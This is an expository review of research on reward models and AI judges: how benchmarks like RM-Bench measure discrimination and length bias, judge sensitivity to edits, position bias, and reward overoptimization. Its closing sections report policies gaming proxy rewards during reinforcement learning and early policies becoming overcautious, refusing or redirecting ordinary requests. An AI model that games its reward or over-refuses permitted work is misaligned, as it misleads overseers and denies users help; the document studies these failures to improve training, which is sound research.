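Benchmarks can also avoid noisy labels by using pairs in which one response contains a known mistake. Earlier benchmarks often paired a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the strong model's style. A reward model can also identify the preferred answer from its formatting. In RewardBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks, the preferred answer to a mathematics problem often has its final result in a box, while the rejected answer has it after the words "# Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which points out this flaw, describes performance on RewardBench as close to saturation.

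In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such clues by taking both responses from the same model, GPT-4o, wherever possible. For chat prompts, they had the model insert factual errors into a correct response, and human annotators checked that the original was accurate and the altered version was not. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts at each problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, using known answers and software tests to check them. The safety pairs are less subtle because one response refuses and the other answers. For harmful requests, the rejected answer also came from a different model that lacked the usual safeguards.

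They then wrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat set, a concise response averages 40 tokens and a detailed one over 350. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Normal group the styles match, in the Easy group the correct response has the richer style, and in the Hard group the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a model that uses length or formatting as a sign of quality will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

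Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows five of the top twenty by average accuracy. The content column is the logit of Normal accuracy, and the style column is half the difference between the logits of Easy and Hard accuracy. Both columns are only a rough guide because they pool very different kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
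| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.74 | −0.26 |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, at 70.1 percent. When the two responses matched in style, its accuracy was almost exactly at the 75 percent threshold. On the Hard pairs its accuracy fell to 46.6 percent, below chance, because length and formatting affected its scores slightly more than correctness did. Poor resolution could lower accuracy to 50 percent but no further, so this result must involve bias. The model scored only 28.4 percent on the Hard mathematics pairs and 30.7 percent on the Hard code pairs.

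Bias also varied more between models than discrimination did. Among the top twenty, Normal accuracy ran from 64.8 to 74.7 percent, while Hard accuracy ran from 33.1 to 69.4 percent, with thirteen models below 50. This is partly because the models were selected by average accuracy, which excludes those with low Normal scores but lets a high Easy score make up for a low Hard one. Still, SOLAR, which is not the best model at recognizing errors, has the highest Hard score because it leans slightly against long and formatted responses. This bias helps on the Hard pairs and hurts on the Easy ones.

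One of the benchmark's examples also shows that a small difference in text need not be a small difference in quality. A correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which means almost even odds under the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, a change nearly twenty times as large as the one caused by the error.

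By most standards, the quality gap between these two explanations is large, since one is right and the other is wrong. The model may have missed it because it doesn't know enough physics. Similarly, a reward model that can't solve a math or coding problem may be unable to recognize a wrong solution. RM-Bench is therefore good evidence that reward models miss important errors in similar texts, but it doesn't measure the smallest quality gap they can detect.

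### Does RM-Bench accuracy predict better policies?

Liu and colleagues checked whether reward models that do well on RM-Bench also produce better policies. They compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the four policies that earlier researchers had trained against them using reinforcement learning. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

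The abstract calls this a strong correlation, which seems too generous given that it is based on only four reward models and its p-value of 0.07 misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The calculation also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code responses tend to share a style. That is reasonable, but other choices might have given a different result. Hard accuracy depends on both discrimination and bias, so the correlation can't show which of the two made the policies better.

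### Similar responses in Preference Proxy Evaluations

Similarity between responses appears to reduce accuracy very little on another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The benchmark includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the responses of two anonymous language models. It reports accuracy separately for several subsets, including one of similar responses, although Frick and colleagues do not explain how they defined similarity.

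The 13 trained reward models were on average only about half a point less accurate on the similar subset than on the full set. No model's accuracy changed by more than two points, and four models did slightly better on similar responses. The table compares some of the 13 models with a baseline that favours the longer response.

| Model | All pairs | Similar responses | Pairs where the shorter response won |
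|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 64.1% | 39.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Longer-response baseline | 59.8% | 61.3% | 6.1% |

This is consistent with the Llama 2 results because the two tests sort pairs differently. Meta's annotators graded how much better one response was, whereas the similar subset presumably groups responses that resemble each other, and these can still differ greatly in quality. The benchmark also excludes tie votes from its accuracy calculation, so every pair counted in the subset is one where a user saw enough difference to pick a winner.

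Length had a much larger effect than similarity. Twelve of the 13 reward models were less accurate when users had preferred the shorter response, and Starling-RM-34B's accuracy fell by almost 24 points. On the similar subset, always choosing the longer response was more accurate than eight of the 13 models. The pairs in which users preferred the shorter response were selected by that outcome, so they may be unusual in other ways, but an inability to tell similar responses apart would not explain accuracy well below 50 percent on them.

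The benchmark also has a set of pairs that should resemble what a reward model is given in training. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem from the same language model and used programs to check which were correct. When nine reward models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, their mean accuracy ranged from 56 to 69 percent, similar to their accuracy on the human votes. Noisy labels can't explain these errors, since programs checked the responses. Missing knowledge might explain many of them. The best model, Athene-RM-70B, chose correctly in 79 percent of pairs from a mathematics benchmark but only 59 percent from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

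### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have made the choice harder. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), for instance, models must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing succeeds only 25 percent of the time, and a separate test covers prompts with several correct answers. Developers have also turned to generative reward models, AI judges trained to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to list the differences between two responses, label each as material or immaterial, and base its verdict on the material ones. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.1 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1 percent for the best model in 2024.

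The improvement is uneven, as the best scores in each domain show. Each figure below may come from a different model.

| RM-Bench domain | Highest among the 2024 top twenty | Highest in the comparison by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics | 71.4% | 86.4% |
| Code | 59.4% | 66.6% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 92.6% |

Reward models no longer do badly on mathematics, but code remains the weakest domain in this comparison, and they have not clearly improved at detecting factual errors in chat. The chat set has only 129 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The 2026 comparison also omits the 2024 leader, and its proprietary judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are two years old, so current frontier models may do considerably better.

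The gain in mathematics appears to come from better problem-solving. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 percent in mathematics but only 54.2 percent on chat. If training had made it better at telling responses apart in general, its chat accuracy should have been higher too. Chen and colleagues do not separate the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, so their results do not show how much of the 2024 bias towards length and formatting remains.

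Training can greatly improve accuracy on specialized tasks. *R²LR* (2026) trained a reward model for edited images and tested it on pairs to which people had given unequal scores. The model ranked 77.2 percent of these pairs as people did, compared with 24.3 percent for a 32-billion-parameter judge without this training. That judge did worse than guessing because it often gave both images the same score, which counted as an error.

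Generative reward models can give different verdicts on the same pair, so repeated sampling can also identify pairs near a particular model's threshold. After an initial round of training, Chen and colleagues sampled eight verdicts on each remaining pair and kept those that the model judged correctly between two and six times. They drew 5,000 comparisons from this group for reinforcement learning. These pairs are difficult for the model, but the responses in them aren't necessarily close in quality.

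## AI judges tested on minimal edits and item difficulty

Benchmark pairs usually differ in many ways at once, so a wrong verdict doesn't show which difference the judge missed. In a more controlled test, researchers change one thing in a text, ask people whether the change matters, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that made RightDiff, ran this test on AI judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They found that the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people had identified.

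### Invariance and sensitivity

The judges had to assess whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Two numbers describe each judge:

- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of claim-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

A language model wrote the edits. Seven types of edit made a claim broader or firmer. For example, a sentence saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin could become a claim about all basins, or a claim that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Harmless edits were meant to change only the wording, length or layout. A model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same, and the judges came from neither family.

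Three people then labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues had good reason to use people for this step. In an earlier version, the checking model also had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim, and it rejected 12 out of 12 edits that made a claim firmer. Its notes identified the change but treated it as unimportant. Keeping that filter would have limited the test to edits that a model already recognised as strengthening the claim.

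The annotators agreed 85 percent of the time. A majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim did so. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless were kept, mainly because the annotators could not agree whether padding a sentence or adding an explanatory phrase changed its claim. The final test therefore has no harmless edits designed to change length. Length is one of the best-documented influences on AI judges, so the test probably makes them look less sensitive to harmless edits than they are.

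S and R need to be reported together, because a judge can get a perfect score on either one without understanding the text. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, so it would pass a test of invariance alone perfectly. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two numbers gives both judges 0.5. A real judge can also raise R and lower S by reacting to smaller changes. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

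### What the judges missed

At those cut-offs, the seven judges kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits (average S = 0.945), but changed it after fewer than a third of the edits that altered the claim (average R = 0.319). The study covers four domains but does not give separate results for them.

| Edit | Example or effect | Usable edits | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain extension | Claim now covers an adjacent field | 25 | 44.5% |
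| Stronger quantifier | "Some" becomes "all" | 31 | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Circumstances of the finding disappear | 33 | 37.9% |
| Tense or modality shift | One observation becomes a standing fact | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Claim covers more people or things | 34 | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | "Markedly" appears | 49 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "May" disappears | 48 | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 22 | 8.4% |
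| More formal wording | Harmless | 54 | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 20 | 2.9% |

The judges detected 38.3 percent of the edits that made a claim broader and 26.2 percent of those that made one firmer. All seven did better on the broader claims, though one did so by only 0.3 points. Edit size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the typical change in length was about 5 percent in both groups. The checking model showed the same pattern on a larger set of edits, detecting 24.1 percent of the broader claims and 8.8 percent of the firmer ones, but nobody had confirmed those edits by hand.

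Nobody measured how much worse each edit made the sentence, so R is not a just-noticeable difference. The results do show that judges can miss changes that most people identify when asked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, though, because the annotators saw both sentences side by side, while the judges graded sentences. People might also overlook a missing "may" if they had to grade each version separately.

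Signal detection theory, another part of psychophysics, offers a way to combine S and R. If a judge's reactions to both kinds of edit are normally distributed with equal spread, the distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(R) − z(1 − S),

where z converts a proportion into a point on the standard normal curve. A judge that reacts to harmless and meaningful edits equally often has a d′ of zero. The d′ values below are calculated from the published S and R.

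| Judge | S | R | d′ | Usable cut-offs | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 1.5 | 9 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 1.2 | 7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.6 | 6 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 1.2 | 4 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.6 | 9 | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 1.1 | 2 | 98% |
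| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.7 | 6 | 97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest R, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does about as well on d′ because it reacts to fewer harmless edits. GLM 4.7 Flash has a lower R but a higher d′ than DeepSeek V4 Flash. These rankings are rough because a single harmless edit changes S by about 0.01, and the highest values of S are based on only two changed verdicts. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so current frontier models may well do better.

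### How the grading scale limits sensitivity

A judge may detect a change and still give the same score because its scale is too coarse. If an edit lowers its impression of a sentence from 7.4 to 6.8, both versions round to 7 on a whole-number scale.

Every judge in the study by Chen and colleagues used at least seven different grades, but some grades were so rare that the number of usable cut-offs ranged from two to nine. GLM 4.7 Flash had only two, which may partly explain its low R. But Llama 4 Scout had six and an even lower R, so coarse grading can't fully explain the low values. More grades also don't guarantee finer discrimination, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine usable cut-offs but gave the same sentence the same grade only 41 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues planned to check how much of the insensitivity would remain with a finer scale, but did not do so.

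Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how much of a scale judges actually use. Three judges scored the same 15,406 responses in five formats. One measure of a scale's effective size is

number of levels = 1 / (probability that two random responses receive the same score).

On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values and mostly chose multiples of five. A judge that spread its scores evenly over five grades would count as having five effective levels. By this measure and a similar one, the judges had 7 to 12 levels on the 0–100 scale, compared with 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. When judges could only accept or reject, two or more responses tied for the top score in 77 to 78 percent of prompts, even though each prompt had only about four responses. Any method that picks one winner must then choose among the tied responses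 at random. The 0–100 scale reduced such ties to between 40 and 47 percent of prompts.

It is less clear how much this matters for training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models, most of them on responses selected in these ways, and detected no difference between formats. However, their experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than 3 to 5 points in win rate.

A judge's internal activations may still hold some of the detail that its verdicts lose. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compared the stated verdicts of 50 judges with predictions from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On RewardBench 2, the stated verdicts matched the labels 62 percent of the time, and the best probe matched them 91 percent of the time. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, the probe's advantage almost vanished (55.5 against 55.1 percent). Probes can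 also learn quirks of a benchmark, so some of the gain on RewardBench 2 may not come from detecting quality better. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor that reads only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picks the labelled winner in 62 percent of that benchmark's pairs.

### Item response models fitted to judges

Minimal edits require people to check every change. Item response models try to learn about a judge from its ratings alone. Choi and colleagues used the graded response model, in which the probability that a response receives at least grade k is

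P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k)))).

Here θ is the quality of the response, α is the discrimination, and β(k) is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving grade k or higher. Suppose α is 2 and the thresholds β(4) and β(5) are 0.5 and 1.5. A response of quality 1 then has a 73 percent chance of getting at least a 4 and a 27 percent chance of getting a 5, so its chance of getting exactly a 4 is 46 percent.

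The items in this model are four versions of the judge's instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but all four share the same estimates of response quality. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to seven judges and checked whether the spread of quality within each grade stayed about the same across the four versions, accepting variation of up to 10 percent. They also required a reliability of at least 0.7. Reliability is the share of variation in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between responses rather than measurement error. No judge passed both checks on every criterion.

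Ratings were least reliable, at 0.34 to 0.53, for whether a line of dialogue was understandable, which judges rated on a two-point scale. For three other criteria, Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, and reliability rose from a range of 0.57 to 0.87 to at least 0.90 for every judge. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further, which fits the finding that judges use only a few levels of a scale, however many they have.

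A comparison with human ratings is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues calculated the gap in typical quality between the responses given the highest grade and those given the lowest, then divided the judge's gap by the human one. The ratio exceeded 1 in almost every case, and for helpfulness on one dataset it ranged from 1.58 to 1.86. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the judges are less sensitive than people, since responses must differ more in quality to receive the extreme grades. But the statistical model estimates quality separately for judges and people, each in its own units, so the ratio doesn't give the smallest difference a judge can detect.

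Choi and colleagues avoid comparing α across judges because one judge may use all five grades while another uses only the top three. The model then has fewer thresholds to fit for the second judge, so the two judges' α values would not mean quite the same thing.

A finer scale can also make judges less stable. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to subtract the judge's own inconsistency from the effect of the wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times larger for ratings from 1 to 5 than for the next most affected task. It was still the largest when they collapsed those ratings to two levels, so the number of grades cannot be the only cause.

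### Cases that are hard for people and for judges

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and AI judges struggle with the same cases. Their data were 1,600 news summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Eight people and 17 open-weight models, with between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, supplied the ratings. An extension of the Rasch model describes them as

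log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c),

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is how strict the rater is, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ(c) is how hard it is to move up from grade c.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to people's and judges' ratings, and the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. They also measured what they call residual hardness, the average distance between the actual ratings and those the fitted model predicts. If the model predicts a 4 from each of four raters and they give 2, 4, 5 and 5, the residual hardness is 1. The correlation between people and judges on this measure was only 0.145. Keeping just the expert annotators and the larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but for residual hardness it was only 0.09. Judges can therefore largely agree with experts on which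 summaries are good but differ from them on which are hard to rate.

The biggest mismatches between the judges and people depended on the criterion being rated. If a rating counts as hard when its residual hardness is above the median, 75 percent of consistency ratings were hard for the judges, compared with 51 percent for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 percent for the judges and 57 percent for people. Consistency may have been harder for the judges because it requires checking the facts in a summary against its source.

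Residual hardness differs from the item difficulty that Cong and colleagues estimated in their earlier study of answer grading. They point out that residual hardness may reflect disagreement between raters or a poor fit of the model. It can also miss errors that all the judges share. If all 17 judges overrate a summary on every criterion, the model will mostly raise its estimate of the summary's quality. The ratings will then look unsurprising, and the summary could count as easy even though it fooled every judge.

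### Mislabelled items that look difficult

Another weakness of item difficulty is that a mislabelled item can look like a hard one. Suppose four judges have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2. On a hard item with a correct label, their chances of a correct verdict might be 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. On an easier item with a wrong label, their chances of matching the label might be 73, 50, 27 and 12 percent. The average is 40 percent in both cases, so average accuracy would make the two items seem equally difficult, even though better judges score worse on the mislabelled one.

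The usual item response models assume that better judges do better. When the data show the opposite, these models have to fit a very high difficulty or an almost flat curve. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, avoided this with a four-parameter version,

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the floor for guessing and d is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label. They fitted each item once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models are moving away from the official answer, and the label is suspect.

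Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. A check in which GPT-5.4 combined the judgments of several strong models found that 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. However, a misconception common to strong models could make a correct label look wrong.

Some of the errors affect RM-Bench's tests of subtle differences. Land and Bikel found Hard pairs in which the correct response was so brief that the detailed one was arguably better despite its inserted error. Preferring the detailed response in such a pair doesn't necessarily show a bias towards length, so RM-Bench's Hard scores may overstate that bias somewhat. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 percent of the detected mislabels, while other reward models agreed with 38 percent. It may have seen similar data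 in training, or its developers may have optimized it too closely for the benchmark. Either would make its benchmark score exaggerate how well it tells responses apart.

### Verdicts that depend on order

An AI judge comparing two responses should pick the same one when their order is swapped. If it picks the response in the same position both times, its verdict has flipped.

Flips should be more common when the responses are close in quality. Suppose a judge has a scale s of 2 quality points and a 1-point bias towards the first response. When the responses are equally good, independent verdicts in the two orders will flip 53 percent of the time. When one response is 5 points better, they will flip about 15 percent of the time. Without the bias, the rates would be 50 and 14 percent, so it is hard to tell from a moderate flip rate whether the cause is noise or bias. A judge with no noise would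 flip every time the quality gap was smaller than its position bias.

Better judges flip their verdicts less often, but none of the judges cited here was free of the problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76 percent for the much older Llama 3 8B. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports flip rates of 32 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 12 to 15 percent for the strongest judges.

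The most direct test of position bias is to have a judge compare a response with itself, so that there is no difference in quality. Gondara and colleagues did this 4,000 times per judge. DeepSeek and Qwen models returned a tie in 96 percent and nearly 100 percent of cases, respectively. A Nemotron model did so in only 42 percent, and otherwise tended to pick the first copy.

Evidence that flips cluster on close pairs is more mixed. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, each limited to about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. But the flipped pairs were hardly more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 versus 0.868. Text similarity is a poor measure of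 the quality gap, so flips could still be concentrated on pairs of nearly equal quality.

The flips also followed a pattern. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article, whether that was the first or the second. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they find little difference in quality. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent when the judge could answer "equal" and also had to reflect before choosing.

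### What a whole evaluation can detect

A judge that can't reliably rank a pair of responses may still reliably rank two models. If one model's responses win 55 percent of comparisons, a single comparison favors the better model only slightly more often than chance, but comparing the models on a thousand prompts will usually show which is better. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest advantage that an evaluation of a given size can detect with a set probability, usually 80 percent.

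Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, give a small example from a project that adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to teach computer science in Chinese. One AI judge made seven comparisons between versions of the model, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. When two versions differed clearly, 11.8 percent of verdicts on the main test flipped with the order. As later versions converged, the rate rose to between 14.6 and 21.5 percent. This is the expected pattern, but with only seven comparisons, the correlation of −0.60 between the size of the difference and the flip rate could easily be due to chance.

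The number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detection is roughly

N ≈ [1 / (1 − η)] × [(0.98 + 0.84 √(0.25 − Δ²)) / Δ]²,

where η is the share of prompts lost to flips and ties, and Δ is the better model's advantage over 50 percent on the rest. If a fifth of the prompts are lost, the exact calculation gives these figures:

| Better model's share of wins | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 113 |
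| 60% | 249 |
| 55% | 983 |
| 53% | 2,737 |
| 52% | 6,159 |

The main test had only 144 prompts, so it could reliably detect only an advantage of 13 points or more. The deployed model and a retrained version won 61 comparisons each, and the team discarded the retrained one. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions, however, the retrained version scored 70.8 percent and the deployed model 67.9 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The judge may still have been right, because multiple-choice questions test knowledge and the two models may have explained things equally well. But the tie was weak evidence that the models were equal, since the test had only about a one in six chance of detecting a 5-point advantage.

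Flips add little to the number of prompts needed. Even with no flips or ties, detecting a 5-point advantage would take 786 prompts, mainly because halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number required. A judge's resolution matters because it affects the size of the advantage. If one model's responses are always 1 point better, they win 62 percent of verdicts from a judge with s = 2 but only 56 percent from a judge with s = 4. With one verdict per prompt and no ties, detecting the difference takes about 130 prompts with the first judge and about 500 with the second.

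Testing on more prompts reduces random error but not bias. If a judge overrates long responses and one model writes longer ones, a larger test only makes the wrong result look more certain. Adding more judges has a similar limit, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not dependably improve reliability. Averaging over prompts can't help best-of-n sampling, which chooses among responses to a single prompt, but it can help reinforcement learning somewhat, because each update combines rewards from many prompts.

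## The view that reward models cannot rank the best responses

If a preference model ranks ordinary responses well but excellent ones badly, its guidance would get worse later in training, when the policy writes mostly high-scoring responses. Several research groups have blamed this weakness for reward hacking late in training. If they are right, developers should focus on how accurately the model ranks high-scoring responses, and errors on other responses matter much less.

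### Anthropic's early version of the argument

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models of up to 52 billion parameters that the AI company Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' choices between two chat responses. When the researchers tested the models only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: sophisticated responses take more capability to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores.

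A reward model's accuracy can drop sharply among the best responses just because their scores are close together. A perfectly calibrated model is right exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from its reward gaps. If its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it will be right on about 73 percent of random pairs, but on only about 60 percent of pairs from the top-scoring tenth of responses, where the gaps are smaller. So a drop in accuracy among the best responses is weak evidence that the model is worse there at detecting a gap of a given size.

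Bai and colleagues also reported that calibration worsened at high scores. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated on ordinary test pairs. But as the policy's training went on, the reward model overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the later versions of the policy. Much of that error arose because the policy added only one reply to a conversation written by other models during training, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests it had also helped write the earlier turns.

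In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Since the two models differed mainly in which comparisons they had seen, the policy was probably earning reward from chance patterns in one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust. As Bai and colleagues note, the experiment can't detect errors that both models share.

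They attributed these failures to a lack of data at high scores, and their harmlessness training is an example. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The reward model could learn from this data what to avoid, but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like, such as one that explains what is wrong with the request. A flat refusal was enough for a very high score. Early policies were overcautious, for instance recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

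Anthropic responded by collecting data where it was missing. Roughly every week, crowdworkers compared responses from the latest policies, and the team used the enlarged dataset to train new reward models and policies. The final reward model correctly ranked 74 percent of pairs from the earliest models, 70 percent of pairs from models that used best-of-n sampling, and 67 percent of pairs from the newest policies. To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, the team trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

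This shows that fresh data help, but the later responses were both better and more like what the next policy would write. So the improvement could have come from training the reward model to tell good responses apart more finely, or from training it on text in the new policy's style.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human annotators. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the procedure ran for four rounds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL distance passed about 200. After four rounds, each restarting the policy from its original state, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances. It did so even when the reward model learned only from the latest round's comparisons, so the benefit did not depend on accumulating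 labels. Using comparisons from all the rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover.

### Whether the top is really the weak spot

In programming, where tests can check the answer, high rewards may be more trustworthy than middling ones. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten responses to each of 164 programming problems, grouped responses with similar rewards and calculated how many in each group were correct. Over ten repetitions, the results varied least for high and low rewards and most for those in between. This may be partly arithmetic, since the share of programs that work can vary less between repetitions when nearly all of them work than when half do.

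The same study also has evidence on the other side. A straight line through the group averages explained 89 percent of the variation in correctness for the untrained policy's responses, but 45 percent for only the top-scoring response to each problem. A narrower range of rewards would lower this figure even if the reward model were equally good everywhere, so the drop is ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's accuracy curve. Over the full range, the figure was 88 percent for the fully trained policy, so reinforcement learning did not make the reward model noticeably less reliable there.

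### Why errors at the top count most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the argument mathematically in *Chasing the Tail*. When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is that response's proxy reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β means more optimization.

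The theorem assumes that the gold reward of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds when a response's gold reward is the share of the starting policy's other responses that it beats. The trained policy's average gold reward is then its win rate against the starting policy. The proxy may rank the responses differently, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

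Let u be a response's proxy reward. Under the starting policy, all values of u are equally likely. After training, their density is

p(u) = exp(u/β) / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)],

where the denominator makes the total probability 1. The KL distance is the average of log p(u) over the trained policy's responses. Neither expression mentions the gold reward, so the distance depends only on β, and when β is small it is close to log(1/β) − 1. A perfect proxy and a badly wrong one move the policy equally far.

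The proxy's errors affect only the quality of the responses that the policy ends up with. If g(u) is the gold reward of a response with proxy reward u, the trained policy's average gold reward is

∫ g(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)],

with the integral running from 0 to 1. An error at u therefore counts in proportion to exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, an error at the very top counts 148 times as much as one at the midpoint. The tenth of responses with the highest proxy rewards makes up 63 percent of what the trained policy writes at β = 0.1, and more than 99 percent at β = 0.02.

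The weighting is steep enough that a reward model can work well even if it misranks most responses. Suppose the proxy ranks the top tenth of responses correctly but reverses the order of the rest. At β = 0.1, the average gold reward is only 0.64, compared with 0.90 for a perfect proxy. But at β = 0.02, it is 0.97, compared with 0.98. If the proxy instead reverses the order at the top, quality looks acceptable after a little optimization and then falls, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide training.

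### Rubrics written to separate excellent answers

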